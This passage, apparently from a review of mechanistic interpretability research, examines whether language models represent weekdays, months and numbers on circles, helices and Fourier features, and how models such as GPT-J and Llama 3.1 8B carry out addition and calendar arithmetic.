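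Engels and colleagues fitted the circular probe to the same calendar prompts they used to test it. As a check, they also tried the plane they had found by clustering Mistral's SAE latents. At layer 8, this plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe. But when they applied the layer 8 probe at layer 6, it had almost no effect (0.029), whereas the SAE plane still gave −2.32. The plane from the SAE, which they trained on general text, therefore seems more stable across layers than the one they fitted to the task.

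They also moved Mistral's layer-5 activations to points inside and outside the circle, using 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2. The model's top answer depended on the angle, which they took as evidence that the angle encodes the day. However, there are only seven possible answers, so even a continuous ring would produce a map of top answers with seven regions. This map therefore can't show whether the model uses points between days, such as the one halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

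### Evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues point out that the activations mostly sit in seven clusters with nothing in between. For the ring to be continuous, points between the clusters would have to represent something, and the representation would have to respond in a regular way to a shift of six hours as well as to a shift of one day. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a general theory of how this could work, in which a feature can take continuous values along a manifold and the cosine similarity between two activations can reflect the shortest distance between them along it.

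To look for intermediate values, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the "very early" phrases lay closer to the previous day on the circle, and the "very late" phrases lay closer to the next day. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. The SAE clusters also placed "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

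The last two examples are weak evidence of continuity, because a model that averaged the vectors for Saturday and Sunday would put "weekend" in the same place. The shifts for "early" and "late" are more relevant, but Engels and colleagues only plotted them, without comparing them with the effect of unrelated phrases or testing whether they changed the model's output.

Calendar dates provide a finer scale than weekdays. Tiblias and colleagues gave models short stories that each mentioned several dates, then tested whether the activations fitted a circle, a line, separate clusters or other shapes. For each shape, they calculated how far apart every pair of dates should be. On a circle of radius one, this distance is

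d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)),

where δ is the gap between the two dates as a fraction of a year. They then looked for the linear projection of the activations whose distances best matched these values, and measured the error on activations they had held out.

Tiblias and colleagues found that dates projected onto a clear circle. A year has far more dates than a week has days, so the gaps between points on this circle are much smaller. Across their time-related tasks, the best-fitting shapes were similar in different model families. Adding noise to the relevant subspaces made the models' answers worse, while the same amount of noise in random subspaces had little effect. But the method uses the dates to choose the projection, and the paper warns that the scores for competing shapes are often close. Noise damages both separate clusters and continuous curves, so these results don't settle what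 lies between two weekdays.

### Steering along the curve

The most direct evidence for continuity comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32, choosing a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the geometry. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer to get one point per day, then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven points.

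The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for all other tokens combined. Taking the square root of each probability turns the list into a point, so outputs can be compared by ordinary distance. The outputs also form a loop in calendar order, because when the model gives Friday the highest probability, it gives most of the rest to Thursday and Saturday.

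Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations matched the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53. These figures compare two fitted curves, and most of the weekday points are interpolated, so the weekday correlations are mainly evidence about how the seven average points are laid out.

In the steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the regions between days by moving the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and at times unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day.

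They scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. The weekday average was 0.34 for steering along the curve and 0.93 for straight-line steering. Part of the gap may exist because steering along the curve changed only the top 64 principal components, while straight-line steering replaced the entire activation.

Wurgaft and colleagues then searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The resulting paths stayed fairly close to the original activation curve, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

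The curve is therefore a useful path for controlling the model's answer, but it is less clear that its intermediate points represent intermediate times. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the company's summary of its own work, describes the natural activations as "seven clusters" and a step along the output curve as a shift of probability from one day to its neighbour. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday therefore gives an output split between the two days, which is different from representing a time between them, such as Tuesday night.

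### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested the curve between the days in several ways. They fitted the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues, but mostly used ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation at the weekday token at layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence, at layer 28 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the model had many layers to process the change.

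The response changed in steps. Moving the activation by the same amount had little effect near one of the seven days but a large effect between two days. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response.

The difference between the layers helps explain the results of Wurgaft and colleagues. Near the end of the network, activations feed almost directly into the logits, so gradually mixing two activations gradually mixes two answers. When Gupta and colleagues used the arithmetic questions from the earlier study, they again found steps at the weekday token at layer 2 and a smooth response at the answer position at layer 28. The two positions also have different roles, since the weekday token holds the day in the question and the answer position holds the day the model is about to give.

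Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity directly, using the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the later activation changes with each number in the earlier one. They calculated the Jacobian's overall size at points on the curve, inside it and outside it. Sensitivity was lowest at the points for the seven days, and zones of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from them like spokes.

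For points on the curve, the next table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the weekday subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
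| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In the two newer models, the pattern is strong along the curve but weak in other directions, while in GPT-2 XL it is weak even along the curve.

The steps may come partly from the output vocabulary, which has separate tokens for the seven days and none for anything in between. When Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday tokens before calculating the output probabilities, the effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose logits followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were also unrelated to weekdays. The vocabulary therefore accounts for a substantial part of the effect on outputs, but not all of it.

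The meaning of low sensitivity is also uncertain. Earlier studies found that small changes to activations a model naturally produces often have less effect than changes elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues therefore take low sensitivity as a sign that the model naturally produces activations in the seven zones but not in the gaps. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes these zones, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The result might also depend on the curve they drew through the seven points. These uncertainties make it important to look for inputs whose activations land in the gaps.

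### What could lie in the gaps

If the circle represents continuous time, the time of day should move an activation from one day towards the next. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that gave a clock time followed by a day, and found that early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

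The model represents the time of day mostly outside the weekday plane. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the plane, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside it. The activation for "late on Monday" is therefore much closer to a sum of "late" and "Monday" than to a point partway between Monday and Tuesday.

Small shifts could still affect the model's predictions, so Gupta and colleagues tested them on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If position on the circle encoded continuous time, moving halfway to the next day would correspond to twelve hours. Moving that far changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Changes of the same size in a direction off the circle that separates late from early moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is the best evidence against the time-of-day interpretation,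 because it shows that the method can change the predicted hour when applied in a direction that encodes time of day.

Alternatively, points between two days might represent uncertainty about which day is meant, which would fit the split outputs that Wurgaft and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied how strongly the sentence favoured one day and read the activation at the final full stop.

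As the sentence became less certain about which of two days was meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to the spoke for one of them. When the sentence gave both days equal weight, the average radius was 21 to 27% smaller than when it stated one day with certainty, and the angle from the nearest spoke barely changed. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave a similar pattern.

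Wurgaft and colleagues found that adding more days made the larger Llama 3.1 70B less certain of the answer, and that the weekday averages formed a series of circles, one for each range of added days. In both studies, uncertainty changes something other than the position around the circle. The evidence is less clear for neighbouring days, which matter most for this question, because their spokes are too close together for Gupta and colleagues to separate the two groups cleanly.

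Activations from ordinary text at first seem to fill the gaps between days on the circle. Gupta and colleagues analysed 32,799 extracts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. The activations for any one day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the groups overlapped.

They then replaced the last word of each extract with each of the other six days. Because the seven versions had the same preceding words, any shift that the context gave to all seven would show up in their average. Subtracting this average reduced the spread to 0.23 radii and left seven distinct clusters. The context had therefore mostly moved the whole arrangement without turning it, since the subtraction would not have removed a rotation.

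### A family with seven members

These results suggest that the days of the week form seven separate points rather than a continuous ring, at least in the models that Gupta and colleagues tested. Some other kind of input might still fill the gaps between the points, but the most plausible candidates do not.

The weekdays still form a feature family without the ring, because equivariance for weekdays is defined only for shifts by whole days, and seven points are enough for that. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, within nine degrees of the 51.4 degrees of an evenly spaced circle, so one rotation carries each day roughly to the next. The experiment with web text also supports treating them as a family, because it suggests that nearly the same arrangement appears in thousands of contexts, with a shift that all seven days share. The seven points also lie mainly in one plane, which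 seven unrelated features would not.

The definition that Engels and colleagues use does not require continuity, although they note that continuity would lower the mixture index. If all seven days were equally common and sat exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon, a line through two corners would contain two sevenths of the points, giving an index of about 0.29. Points spread evenly around a circle would give about 0.22. Both are well below the scores of most GPT-2 clusters, so either arrangement would be a good candidate for a two-dimensional feature by this measure.

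The patching experiments are also unaffected, because they moved activations from one whole day to another. The interpretation of the curve between the days does change. Researchers can steer along it, but a point a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday may not stand for a particular time.

Weekdays may also be unusually likely to appear as separate points, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. Calendar dates fall between the two, and nobody has yet shown whether the date circle that Tiblias and colleagues found would pass the same tests.

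## Numbers represented by periodic (Fourier) features

The last digits of whole numbers repeat in a cycle, as weekdays do, and so does the alternation of odd and even. A model can represent each of these patterns as a circle and place a number on several circles at once. A cosine and a sine with the pattern's period give the number's position on each circle, and this pair of coordinates is called a Fourier feature. Researchers first found such features in small networks trained only on arithmetic, and later in language models trained on ordinary text. Researchers still disagree about how much language models depend on these features for addition.

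### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, totals wrap around, as on a clock face where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (a tiny version of the architecture behind most language models) to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully shown that they can track a mechanism forming before behaviour changes.

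The trained network places each number a on a circle at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. It then adds angles using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The right-hand sides contain only products of coordinates the network already has. In the last step, each candidate answer c gets a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer. This cosine is the inner product of the point for a + b with the point for c, so a linear layer can compute it.

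With a single circle, the correct answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours. The 113 numbers are 3.2 degrees apart, so the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 times as much. On a circle with a different frequency, other numbers are neighbours, so adding the scores from several circles widens the gap. This network used five circles, and a sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

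Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and found that some networks with the same kind of circles use another method. These networks take the average of the two points:

½(point a + point b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and doubling that angle gives the answer. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza method because the possible answers divide the disc into slices. It works poorly when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks can compensate by using additional circles on which those pairs are not opposite. One network using this method got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers kept only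 one of its circles and 91.4% when they kept three.

The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which attention layers can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Networks with fixed attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, while those with standard attention tended to learn the clock. A circle of numbers is therefore evidence about how a network represents its inputs, but it doesn't show how the network adds them.

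*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one strategy, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In this account, each neuron's activation follows a cosine wave, and the neuron is active for a group of answers close together on one circle. Combining neurons from different circles leaves one answer that fits them all.

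### Fourier components in pretrained models

These networks learned a circular task, so circles are less surprising in them than in a model trained on text. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied ordinary addition in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). After they trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, it answered 99.7% of unseen problems correctly.

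They converted each layer's output directly into logits for the numbers from 0 to 520 to see what that layer contributed. They then applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves with different periods. Among the short waves, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. When the model added 15 and 93, for example, one layer raised the logits of all even numbers, while many others mainly raised those of numbers near 108. The long waves therefore give the approximate size of the answer, and the short waves distinguish between nearby numbers.

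The researchers tested this by removing either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about ten or less) from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers (which process each token's vector separately), or both. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
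| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also changed as expected. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model tended to get the last digit right but miss by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly determine its remainders. The division isn't strict, because removing short waves from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

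The Fourier features came from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from scratch, it reached 94.4% accuracy and had no prominent short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained from scratch. When they gave it the pretrained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs.

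Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, suggest why training on addition may not be enough to produce periodic features. If every number is a single token, the task doesn't require the model to work with remainders. If a long number is split into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. Models they trained from scratch on nine-digit addition did develop features with periods 2, 5 and 10. In a similar experiment with numbers in base 15, the features had periods 3, 5 and 15.

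### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without training them further. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

In GPT-J, the activations for these numbers vary along a roughly straight line as well as around circles. A point that moves along a line while circling it traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for number a as a generalised helix:

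h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The list contains nine functions of a, and the fitted matrix C gives each of them a direction in the model's activations. The "nine parameters" of the fit are therefore nine coordinates for each number, and C has many more entries. One of the nine functions, the sine at period 2, contributes nothing to the fit because it is zero for every whole number. The researchers also used some judgement in choosing the periods. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, and they included period 100 partly because we write numbers in base 10.

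Because the numbers lie on a helix, they form a feature family whose transformation combines a rotation and an offset. Going from any number to the next adds a fixed amount along the line and turns the four circles by 180, 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees. In GPT-J, however, the line breaks sharply at 100, where three-digit numbers begin.

The sum 7 + 8 shows how the circles could work together.

| Period | Angle for 7 | Angle for 8 | Sum, after removing full turns | Meaning |
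|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | Its last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 25.2° | 28.8° | 54° | Its last two digits are 15 |

At period 10, the coordinates are (−0.31, −0.95) for 7 and (0.31, −0.95) for 8. The first identity gives a cosine of −0.10 − 0.90 = −1 and the second gives a sine of 0, so the sum is at 180 degrees. The circle with period 100 would be enough by itself if the model could read it perfectly, but 15 and 16 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees at period 10. The model still needs the straight line to distinguish 15 from 115, which has the same position on all four circles.

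Circles may also be more robust to noise than a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations and simulated addition along it. Although the line fitted well (R² = 0.997), this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

### Patching the helix into GPT-J

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the right number's activation. They then measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they patched in the right number's whole activation, or only its first nine principal components. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

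| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix has an advantage over the principal components because its formula includes the number's value, while the components can include variation that doesn't matter for arithmetic. Its better performance on addition is therefore good evidence for the formula, but doesn't rule out another set of nine coordinates that would do as well. The helix did worse than the components on three of the tasks, so the activations probably contain other numerical structure.

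Several checks support the result for addition. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the remaining 20%, while one fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix directions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. Patching in the helix at the first number also had a strong effect in Pythia and Llama.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the clock method. At the last token of the prompt, a helix for a + b described the activation well, and at some layers its nine coordinates worked better than 27 principal components. They then traced the calculation through the model's 28 layers:

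- Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
- MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b.
- MLP layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The division between building and reading is based on the effect of each MLP layer. The helix for a + b describes the outputs of layers 14 to 18 increasingly well, and these outputs mostly affect the answer through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, more of the effect goes directly to the logits. About 1% of the model's neurons are enough to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b preserved roughly three quarters of the model's performance.

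They suspect that layers 14 to 18 use trigonometric identities to combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, but they couldn't isolate this step. This gap is significant because the clock and pizza algorithms differ in exactly this step. The evidence for the calculation's inputs and outputs is much stronger than the evidence that the model uses the clock.

The case is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for a + b had less effect at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use other methods as well, possibly because its MLP layers have a different design.

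GPT-J's mistakes in addition are consistent with a periodic representation of numbers. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. These errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that they didn't come from forgetting to carry. The researchers attribute them to the final step, where the model reads out the answer, because the logits rise and fall with a period of 10 and numbers 10 away from the right answer also get high logits.

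### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe number representations differently. They trained a circular probe for each digit of a number, with the digits 0 to 9 spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle. On numbers held out from training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%, and a single circular probe for the whole number was correct less than 1% of the time. The result is more surprising for Llama, which has a single token for each number up to 999, than for Mistral, which has one token per digit.

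For the last digit, this circle is the same as the helix's circle with period 10. For the tens digit, it differs slightly from the helix's circle with period 100. The numbers 40 and 47 are both at 144 degrees on the tens-digit circle, but at 144 and 169.2 degrees on the period-100 circle. A number's angles on the two circles never differ by more than 32.4 degrees, so a probe trained on one circle could partly detect the other.

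Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5. The answer matched the intended number exactly in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and was close to it in about half. Editing a straight-line representation of the value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

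Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or may pass some information on before the edited layer. The helix suggests a more specific reason for the last digit. Adding 5 changes whether a number is odd or even, so an edit that leaves the period-2 circle unchanged would give later layers contradictory information.

### When a Fourier peak is misleading

A strong periodic pattern in the embeddings doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in counts of how often each number appears in the training text. They also tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder after division by, for example, 2 or 10 from its embedding, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). With a transformer's embeddings, the classifier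 scored 96 for odd or even and 85 for the last digit. With embeddings from an LSTM, an older kind of network, it scored close to zero, although the LSTM was trained on the same text and had a larger peak at period 10.

Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a classifier to work. A simplified version of their example represents each two-digit number by the sum of its digits. The average sum rises by one with each step in the last digit from 0 to 9, which produces a peak at period 10. But 16, 25 and 34 all have the value 7, so the value doesn't determine the last digit. The peak depends on the average for each last digit, not on how widely the individual values are scattered around it.

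This is a good objection to studies that rely on Fourier peaks alone. It is weaker against the studies of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which also changed the periodic features and measured the effect on the answers. Fu and colleagues themselves found that pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters pass the classifier test almost perfectly for periods 2, 5 and 10.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe from sine and cosine waves that can identify numbers it never saw in training. It was nearly perfect on the embeddings of most models they tried. In Llama 3 1B, it misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting the embeddings of those numbers to fit the wave pattern cut the model's error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment is small, but it tests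 the pattern by improving a model rather than damaging it.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely follow the pattern. It got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate addition does not require periodic embeddings. The model's later layers might still build periodic features, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's helix works much better after the first layer than in the embeddings.

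In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied layers beyond the embeddings, but only in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. In six models, wave-based probes usually recovered numbers from ordinary text with over 90% accuracy, and a probe trained on one middle layer generally worked on the others. They also report that eight models share the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest count that gave perfect agreement, so the exact number isn't important, but agreement on random tokens was much lower.

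The researchers then steered activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer, which fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. They supplied the correct answer and chose the best steering strength for each layer, so the result shows that later layers can use an answer in this form, but not that the models could compute it without this help.

### Many narrow rules

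Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models add by combining many narrow rules, or heuristics, rather than by using a single method. In their account, each heuristic slightly raises the logits of some possible answers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and most of the detail comes from Llama 3 8B.

They used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic, then looked at individual neurons in the second half of the model. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. For "226 − 68 =", several of these neurons are active at once, and together they favour 158.

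Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. This figure partly reflects their choice of categories, because they defined the types by looking at the neurons and counted a match when at least 60% of the relevant prompts overlapped. The removal experiments are stronger evidence. Switching off all neurons of one type reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Removing neurons that matched a particular prompt also did much more harm than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

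The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. A neuron that reads the helix's circle with period 10 and becomes active only above a threshold will respond to a few neighbouring last digits, which looks like a rule about remainders. A neuron that reads the circle with period 2 will look like a rule for odd or even numbers, and one that reads the line or the circle with period 100 can look like a rule for a range. McCracken and colleagues describe neurons of this kind in networks trained on modular addition, including networks that use the clock. Finding many narrow neurons therefore doesn't rule out a common algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider these features only part of the mechanism.

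The pattern of errors doesn't show which account is right either. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a robust algorithm should not fail on some sums and succeed on others. But when they examined Llama 3 8B's wrong answers, they found plenty of matching rules, which gave the correct answer slightly less total support. A clock with a noisy reading step could fail in the same way.

The helix and heuristics accounts differ on what happens between the inputs and the answer. In the helix account, the model first builds a representation of a + b, which later neurons read. The heuristics account doesn't require this shared representation, because each rule can respond to the inputs separately. The patching results favour the helix account in GPT-J, where nine coordinates for a + b carry much of the information that determines the answer. The results in Llama are more compatible with separate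 rules, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the Llama neurons Nikankin and colleagues found look different from those in GPT-J.

Narrow rules could build the helix even in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work on small pizza networks in which many neurons, each contributing a small part, approximate the integral that converts half the angle of the sum into the full angle. If layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J work similarly, a large set of narrow rules would carry out the trigonometry.

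## Calendar questions: whether the model computes on the circle

A model that represents months on one circle and numbers on several others could answer "what month is six months after August?" in two ways. It could rotate around the circle of months. If each month is 30 degrees and December is at zero, August is at 240 degrees. Adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February. Or it could treat August as the number 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

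Both methods answer every such question correctly, so correct answers can't show which one a model uses. The methods differ in their intermediate steps. On the circle of months, 2 and 14 are the same point, so a model that rotates never needs to represent the intermediate sum, 14. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found this sum in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Where the month and the interval meet

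The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. For intervals of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

Most of its errors came from questions that pass the end of the cycle. For intervals of up to two cycles, it was always right when the starting month's number and the interval added up to 12 or less, but only 68% of the time when the sum was between 13 and 24. A circle has no starting point, so a model that computes by rotating around it should answer "four months after November" as accurately as "four months after January". The pattern is only suggestive evidence against rotation, because questions that pass December also tend to involve longer intervals.

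Feucht and colleagues studied the last token of the prompt to find where the calculation happens. The activation there contains both the month and the interval, so replacing all of it would change both. They separated the two with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a small subspace that holds one chosen variable.

Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and a second prompt asks for six months after October. If we could transfer only the starting month, the model should answer December, which is two months after October. DAS looks for k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, that make this happen. If h₁ is the activation for the original prompt and h₂ the one for the second, the edited activation is

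h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁).

This replaces the k coordinates along those directions and leaves the rest of h₁ unchanged. Training adjusts R, but not the model, to make the intended answer more likely. The score is the percentage of test pairs for which the model gives that answer.

The researchers searched separately for the starting value, the interval and the answer. The pattern changed at the layer 18 MLP. The table shows the test scores just before and after that MLP.

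| Task | Starting value, before | Interval, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After this MLP, the score for the starting month drops by about 80 points, which suggests that the MLP combines the month and the interval into an answer. In plain addition, the two inputs are already harder to separate before the MLP.

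These scores are better evidence for where the calculation happens than for what the subspaces represent. DAS trains the subspace to change the output. The test pairs were new, but nearly every prompt in them must also have appeared in training, because the researchers drew 3,584 training pairs from the fewer than 200 month questions that the model answered correctly.

### Looking for the circle at the last token

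If the model rotated around the circle of months, we would expect to find the answer's position on that circle at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues easily found a circle at the token that names the month, but couldn't reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

This is weaker evidence against rotation than it seems, because the search covered only the top five principal components. Engels and colleagues had already shown that such a search can miss a circle. The leading components of Mistral's last-token activations showed no obvious circle of answers, but a very clear one appeared at layer 25 after they subtracted everything that depended on the starting day alone or the interval alone.

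Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, made a similar subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts said, for example, that the time from January to March was the same as the time from May to a month the model had to supply. They subtracted the average effects of each month and each pair of months from the activation, leaving only the part that depended on all three months together. Around layers 17 and 18, this remainder became organised by the answer, and removing it from those layers onward sharply reduced accuracy.

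Layer 18 can therefore contain a structure organised by the answer month, at least for that task. This doesn't show that the model reached the answer by rotating.

Arora and colleagues also found clear structure that the model hardly used. The parts of the activation that depended jointly on March and May, or on May and January, were organised by the interval between the two months, but removing them barely affected the answers.

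### Moving a sum from one task to another

The best evidence for ordinary addition comes from patching activations between tasks. Feucht and colleagues took the layer 18 activation from a question such as "what month is six months after August?" and patched it into an addition prompt with different numbers. They changed only the directions that DAS had found for the answers to the two tasks.

In over 60% of cases, the model then answered with the sum from the month question, 14, or with that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. The extra 100 may appear because calendar questions never involve hundreds, so the patched activation doesn't specify that digit.

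A position on the circle of months could not produce this result, because 2 and 14 share the same position. Patching also produced different numbers for questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15, which both lead to March.

When the model answered a month question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the same patching test still produced the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month, which would also explain why questions that pass December are harder.

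Patching also works in the other direction. An activation from "6 + 8 =" patched into a month question tends to make the model answer February, whatever the question was. These patches gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks, and for months they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

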